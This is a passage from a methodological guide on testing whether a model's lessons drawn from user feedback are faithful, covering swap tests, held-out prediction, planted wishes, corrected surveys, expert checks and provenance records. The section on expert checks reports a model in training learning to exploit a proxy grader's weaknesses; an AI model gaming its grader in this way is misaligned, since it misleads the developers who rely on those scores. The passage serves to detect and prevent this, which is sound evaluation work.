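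1. Draw a random sample of conversations that produced lessons.
2. Run the interpreter again on each conversation with its real reaction, to see how much lessons vary by chance.
3. Run it with the reaction removed, which gives the no-feedback baseline.
4. Run it with the reaction flipped, or replaced by one from another conversation.
5. Ask someone who doesn't know which version is which to mark whether each new lesson makes the same main claim as the original.

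Suppose 85 of 100 lessons keep their main claim after the user reactions are shuffled. Those claims do not depend on the particular reaction, because the interpreter also made them after a different one. Across all the developer's lessons, the share that keep their main claim is probably between 77% and 91%. The other 15 claims may not depend on the reaction either. If rerunning the interpreter on the real reactions changes 10 claims in 100, random variation between runs could explain most of the 15.

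If the model makes the same claim after the developer swaps the user's reaction for a different one, the claim may still be true, because the conversation may support it. But the developer shouldn't count the reaction as additional evidence for it.

Flipping works better than shuffling for clicks. If 60% of clicks are thumbs-ups and 40% are thumbs-downs, shuffling leaves a conversation with the same kind of click 52% of the time. Shuffling suits written reactions, provided the conversations are similar, because an interpreter would probably ignore a request to label the y-axis if it followed the Python answer. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes a matched shuffle used to test whether a model's reviews of scientific papers were generic. For papers in the *Nature* family of journals, the test compared each model-written review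 with human reviews of a different paper from the same journal and broad field. Generic comments would overlap with the wrong paper's reviews almost as much as with the right one's.

Removing reactions and shuffling them can give very different results. *DuoLM* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested a model that predicts how many stars a reader will give a book from the reader's earlier books and ratings. Removing the earlier ratings raised its prediction loss by 0.1051, but shuffling them among the same reader's books raised it by only 0.0042. The ratings seem to have helped mainly by showing how generous the reader was, not which books the reader had liked. Shuffling may also have had a smaller effect because many of the swaps exchanged one five-star rating for another. A developer who had only removed the ratings could easily have concluded that the model was learning readers' tastes.

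An interpreter can also pass the swap test and still make up its reasons. For example, it might write after a thumbs-up that users like short answers, and after a thumbs-down that they want more explanation. The direction of the lesson depends on the click, but the click contains no information about length. Developers should therefore compare the topics of the lessons as well as their claims. If nearly all the lessons concern length, whatever the reaction, the topic came from the interpreter and not from the feedback.

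### Training on shuffled reactions

The swap test examines lessons, but a developer also needs to know whether the reactions affected the trained model. To find out, the developer can have the same interpreter write three sets of lessons about the same conversations, one from real reactions, one from shuffled reactions and one from no reactions. The developer then trains a separate copy of the same starting model on each set, with the same settings.

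Suppose training on the real set raises users' ratings by 6 points and training on the shuffled set raises them by 5. Matching reactions to the right conversations accounts for about 1 point, and the other 5 come from material the interpreter could have written without knowing which reaction belonged to which conversation. A developer who compared the new model only with the untrained one would mistakenly attribute all 6 points to user feedback.

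One training run per set is not enough. In an experiment from *Probe with Participation Trophies*, 16 runs with random rewards improved a model's accuracy by 4.5 points on average, but the best run raised it from 13.5% to 80%. A developer who had seen only that run would have thought the rewards were excellent. Training several times on each set, with matched starting weights, reduces this risk.

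There seems to be no published comparison of models trained on lessons from real clicks with models trained on lessons from shuffled ones, but researchers have done parts of this test. Liu and colleagues trained models on answers written with and without users' complaints. Lee and colleagues shuffled explanations among molecules, though without changing any model's weights.

The comparison can also miss a real benefit if a model grades the results. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found, using deliberately corrupted answers, that a model judge often fails to notice improvements that came from a user's complaint. Models trained on the real and shuffled sets might then score the same even though users would prefer the one trained on the real set. New users are better judges for the final comparison because they know what they wanted.

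### Predicting what the user does next

A lesson about a person should help predict what they do later. To test this, a developer splits each user's history at a date, has the interpreter write lessons from the earlier part, and has another model predict the user's later reactions. That model makes each prediction three times, once with the user's own lesson, once with the no-feedback baseline, and once with a lesson about another user chosen at random.

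For each later user reaction, let *p*_L be the probability the model gave that reaction when it had the lesson, and *p*_B the probability when it had the baseline. The lesson's gain in bits is the average of log₂(*p*_L/*p*_B) over all these reactions.

Suppose the assistant later offers the Python user a short and an explained version of several answers, and the user picks the short one 70% of the time. With the baseline, the model gives the short version a 60% chance. If the lesson raises this to 70%, the gain is

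0.7 × log₂(0.70/0.60) + 0.3 × log₂(0.30/0.40) ≈ 0.03 bits per choice.

If the lesson raises it to 95%, the result is −0.44 bits. The lesson would correctly identify which version the user usually prefers, but it would make the model's predictions so overconfident that the model would predict better without it.

Comparing against another user's lesson shows how much of the gain is personal. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison in *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity*, with 147 people who had each had at least two conversations with an assistant. One model wrote a description of how a person behaves, a second model used it to play the user in a given task, and a judge compared the result with the real conversation. A description of a random other person made the imitation much more realistic than no description. A description based on the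 same person's other conversation was modestly better still, provided the model writing it had been trained to write such descriptions. Much of the benefit therefore came from information about how people in general talk to assistants, though it would have looked like knowledge of the individual if the study had not also tested a random person's description.

Those 147 people came from a dataset that Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *ThoughtTrace*. The researchers recruited 1,058 people to do everyday tasks with one of 20 models. While chatting, participants privately noted why they sent each message and what they thought of each answer. Three frontier models then predicted users' next messages. When the models could see the notes, the average similarity between predicted and real messages rose from 21.6 to 30.6 out of 100. Users' real reasons help prediction, although a note written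 just before a message may reveal most of its content. A developer could add a third condition, in which the models see an interpreter's guesses at the users' reasons, and measure how much of the nine-point gain those guesses provide.

Hwang and colleagues' flight task was also a held-out test, because their system's guesses about a user had to predict a later choice. Those choices are easier to collect than clicks. A user who clicks on 0.6% of turns, the rate in the Google logs, needs more than 300 turns on average to leave two clicks, so developers will usually have to predict edits, retries and follow-up messages instead of clicks.

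Developers can use this test to reject lessons that don't predict user feedback, but it doesn't show which accurate lessons they should act on. For example, "This user clicks when praised" might predict thumbs-ups very well, yet a developer may not want to train a model on it.

### Planting a known wish

Developers rarely know why a real user clicked, but they can test the interpreter on simulated users whose reasons they choose in advance. They give each simulated user a hidden wish, then let it talk to the assistant and give feedback about as rarely as real users do. The interpreter reads only the log, and the developers compare the lesson it draws with the hidden wish.

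A test with simulated users needs to include unusual wishes as often as common ones. If 90 of 100 users want brevity, an interpreter that always writes "brevity" scores 90%. Suppose instead that half want brevity and half want detail, and the interpreter writes "brevity" for 95% of the first group and 80% of the second. The 15-point difference measures how much its lessons depend on what users want. The test should also include users who have no opinion and click out of courtesy, and the interpreter should write no lesson for them.

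In earlier experiments with planted preferences, such as those by Kleine Buening and colleagues and by Tsaknakis and colleagues, users replied in words. An experiment in which users only clicked would be a harder test.

The main weakness is that simulated users are not much like real ones. Mehri and colleagues note in their October 2026 study that when a simulator lacks information about someone, it fills the gap with assumptions and tends to behave like a generic user. They measured the problem by having a model describe the user in a real conversation, simulating the conversation from that description, and scoring the simulated user's fidelity from 1 to 10.

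| How the system produced the description | Average fidelity |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, untrained | 3.41 |
| GPT-5.5, untrained | 3.90 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, trained on improved descriptions | 4.95 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, untrained, with ten rounds of feedback on each description | 6.10 |

The feedback, which explained how the simulated user had differed from the real one, helped far more than using a larger model. But even the best average score left plenty of room for improvement, and the test was fairly easy because each description came from the same conversation the simulator had to reproduce. GPT-5.4 mini played the user, the assistant and the judge. As the judge, it agreed with the researchers' rankings on 88 of 100 pairs, though they had left out pairs that it scored equally.

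A simulated user is a language model that fills gaps with generic assumptions about people. The interpreter probably makes similar assumptions, so it will interpret simulated users more accurately than real ones. Failure to recover the wishes planted in simulated users is therefore strong evidence against an interpreter, but success is only weak evidence in its favour.

Using a different model family for the simulated users may help. A developer can also generate the clicks with a simple program, as Morandi and Viswanathan did, so that no model's idea of a typical user affects them. The developer has to set how often each kind of user clicks, and the results are only as realistic as those rates.

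### Surveying some users and correcting the rest

A developer can ask a random sample of users why they gave their feedback and compare their answers with the interpreting model's explanations. The survey needs the same precautions as any request for users to confirm an inference, such as listing rival explanations in random order. The comparison shows how often the model is wrong, and the developer can use it to correct the model's totals for all users.

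Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a general method for this. Let *f* be 1 when the interpreter attributes a thumbs-up to brevity and 0 otherwise, and let *y* be 1 when the user gives brevity as the reason. With *N* thumbs-ups from users outside the survey and *n* from users in it, the corrected share is

θ̂ = (average of *f* over the *N*) − (average of *f* − *y* over the *n*).

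The corrected estimate is the interpreter's estimate minus its average error among people who answered the survey. Suppose the interpreter attributes 80% of all thumbs-ups to brevity. Among 400 surveyed users, it attributes 79% to brevity, but 52% of the users give that reason. It overstates brevity by 27 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 80% − 27%, or 53%.

The 95% margin of error is

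±1.96 × √(σ²_(f−y)/*n* + σ²_f/*N*),

where σ²_(f−y) is the variance of the interpreter's errors in the survey and σ²_f is the variance of its labels. If *N* is very large, the second term hardly matters.

The margin depends on how the errors are distributed. In the best case, the interpreter recognises everyone who clicked because of brevity and wrongly adds another 27% of users. In a much worse case, its labels are unrelated to the reasons users give. Both cases produce the same averages, 79% for the interpreter and 52% for users.

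| Estimate | Errors all in one direction | Labels unrelated to users' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Survey alone | 52% ± 4.9 | 52% ± 4.9 |
| Corrected | 53% ± 4.4 | 53% ± 6.3 |
| Corrected, with tuning | 53% ± 4.1 | 52% ± 4.9 |

All the estimates are far from 80%, so the developer can detect the interpreter's bias from the survey whichever row they use. Adding the interpreter's labels to the survey makes the estimate more precise only if those labels contain information about users. If they don't, the simple correction is less precise than the survey alone.

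The last row uses a later version of the method, in which the estimate is the survey average plus a number λ times the difference between the interpreter's averages inside and outside the survey. When the labels are useless, the best λ is zero, so the estimate is just the survey average. With enough data, this version is never less precise than the survey alone. In the first column, it makes 400 answers as informative as about 560.

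Martinon, Merad and Raki (2026) describe GLIDE, an open-source library with several versions of the method, in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference*. They recommend standard confidence intervals when there are at least 50 human labels and a resampling method when there are fewer. In their simulations, 500 human labels and 1,000 model labels together gave estimates about as precise as 1,100 human labels would when the correlation between human and model labels was 0.9, but only about as precise as 500 would when it was 0.1. They also applied the library to a public collection of 568 conversations with AI agents that experts had labelled for safety risks. This is a realistic evaluation task, but it doesn't involve interpreting users' reactions.

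The correction works with any interpreter, however poor, but depends heavily on who answers the survey. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) explain in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* that the people surveyed must be comparable to everyone else. If people who clicked because of brevity are too hurried to answer surveys, every version of the method will underestimate how often brevity was the reason, and so will the survey on its own. A developer also shouldn't use the same survey answers to train the interpreter and to correct it, because the interpreter would look more accurate than it is and the intervals would be too narrow.

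As with pooled clicks, an overall figure can hide differences between groups. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) proposes collecting more human answers from the groups for which a model's error is largest. The method predicts that error from people's demographic details, updates the prediction after each batch of answers, and weights the answers to correct for the uneven sampling.

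If the survey includes people who didn't click, it can also measure how often satisfied and dissatisfied users click, which Morandi and Viswanathan had to assume.

This doesn't identify which lessons are wrong, but an error of 27 points is a good reason not to use the lessons as they are.

The notes in ThoughtTrace record users' reactions at the time, so they don't rely on memory and can be compared directly with models' guesses. Jin and colleagues gave GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each conversation, including the user's next message if there was one, and asked what the user had thought of the last answer. The guesses averaged 2.54 on a scale from 1 (no overlap with the user's note) to 5 (full overlap). Guesses about why users had sent a message averaged 2.93. A model did the scoring, and even two honest descriptions of the same reaction might not score 5, but these results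 suggest that current models often miss the main point.

The notes also revealed about 1,000 cases of dissatisfaction, compared with 450 in the messages. An interpreter that reads only the log would have missed more than half of them. When the researchers trained a small model on answers revised with the help of the notes, it won 47.9% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult requests, compared with 44.0% when the revisions were based on users' messages. Part of that gain may have come from having more unsatisfactory answers to learn from. The researchers also acknowledge that writing notes can change how people think about an answer.

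### Checking with experts during training

A grader that works well at the start of training can fail later, once the model has learned to exploit its weaknesses. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested a way to catch this in time:

1. Train the model against a cheap grader, called a proxy, for a fixed number of steps.
2. Have an expert score a small sample of the model's latest answers.
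3. Continue if the expert's scores have held up.
4. If they have clearly fallen, stop, collect the expert's written feedback on new answers, and update the proxy before continuing.

In the version that updated the proxy's prompt, the researchers checked 100 answers every 50 steps. In another version, they fine-tuned the proxy on the expert's feedback. The fine-tuned proxies were harder to exploit, so the researchers just updated them every few hundred steps.

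In one experiment, Qwen3-8B learned to write short stories. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 learned to plan experiments in AI alignment research. Stronger models took the place of human experts, with Claude Opus 4.1 used for the stories and Claude Opus 4.5 for the plans.

Training directly on the expert's scores took on the order of 100,000 samples and raised them by 39 points out of 100 for stories and 18 for plans. The researchers measured how much of this gain the other methods recovered and how many fewer expert samples those methods needed.

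| Proxy | Stories, Qwen3-8B | Research plans, Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Never updated | 8% | 39% |
| Prompt updated from feedback | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer samples | Up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on feedback | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer; 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

For research plans, updating the prompt was no better than leaving the proxy unchanged. Even with the unchanged proxy, the researchers needed some expert scores to decide when to stop.

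Proxies trained on written feedback were much more robust than those trained on scores alone. When the researchers trained a story proxy only on the expert's scores, the model began to exploit it within 200 steps of every update. A proxy trained on the same amount of data with full written feedback recovered the whole gain. Proxies trained on the written feedback without its scores did as well as those trained on both. This supports collecting users' own words where possible, though the critiques in this study were longer and more detailed than most users' comments.

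A single check before training would not have been enough, because an expert also needs to review what the model currently writes. In later rounds, the proxy sometimes still agreed with the expert about which answers were better even as the expert's scores for the model fell. When the researchers restarted from the original model, proxies from the second and third rounds allowed a full recovery, but the first-round proxy, which had learned only from the original model's stories, did not.

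The researchers ran each method only once or twice, on two tasks, and human experts would be less consistent than one model. Experts also don't necessarily know what a particular user prefers, so developers need regular ratings from users to check lessons about preferences.

### Keeping each lesson's evidence

All of these tests are easier if the developer can trace every lesson back to its source. For the Python click, a provenance record would contain:

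- the thumbs-up itself, with its time and the message it was attached to
- the conversation, or a secure link to it
- the interpreter's version and instructions
- the lesson, along with the no-feedback baseline
- any later notes, training examples and models that used the lesson

With this record, a later interpreter can return to the original click, and the developer can find everything derived from a lesson that fails a test or from a conversation that the user deletes. The developer can also see when several notes are based on the same click and avoid counting them as separate evidence.

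ThoughtTrace has part of this structure. Each message has an identifier and a time, and each of the user's notes has its own time and label and is attached to a particular message. A feedback pipeline would also have to record what happened to each lesson later.

Deleting a lesson from a database doesn't remove its effect on a model already trained on it. The developer would have to retrain from the original model without the lesson, and few developers would do that for one click. They might do it for a whole batch of lessons from a faulty interpreter, but only if they knew which lessons were in the batch.

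Keeping the evidence also creates a privacy risk that is hard to remove. Mehri and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 mini a description of someone's behaviour in one conversation and asked which of four other descriptions was of the same person. The descriptions were meant to leave out the conversation's topic. The model was right 51% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Removing names and topics from stored lessons may not make them anonymous, so developers need to limit who can see the records and how long they keep them.

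### What developers have tried

Researchers have tried parts of all six approaches, mostly on public logs, benchmarks or simulated users. Companies such as Meta and Cursor compare new models in live use, but they measure whether users click, stay or keep the code, not whether a lesson matches what a user meant. No company appears to have published a fidelity test of an interpreter in its own product.

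| Test | Closest published use | Still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Swap test | Removing real complaints (Don-Yehiya and colleagues); shuffling book ratings (Wu and colleagues) | Flipping clicks, and training on lessons from shuffled ones |
| Held-out prediction | Real users' next messages (Jin and colleagues) | Checking lessons from clicks against later reactions |
| Planted intent | Simulated users who reply in words (Kleine Buening and colleagues) | Users who mostly stay silent or click out of courtesy |
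| Corrected survey | Safety ratings on a public benchmark (Martinon and colleagues) | Users' reasons for clicking |
| Expert checks | Two tasks with a stronger model as the expert (Ye and Benton) | Regular checks by human experts or users |
| Provenance records | A dataset that links notes to messages (Jin and colleagues) | Tracing lessons into trained models and withdrawing them |

The swap test is the easiest to start with because it needs no new user data. For 100 logged conversations, it requires 300 extra runs of the interpreter, and someone has to compare the lessons.
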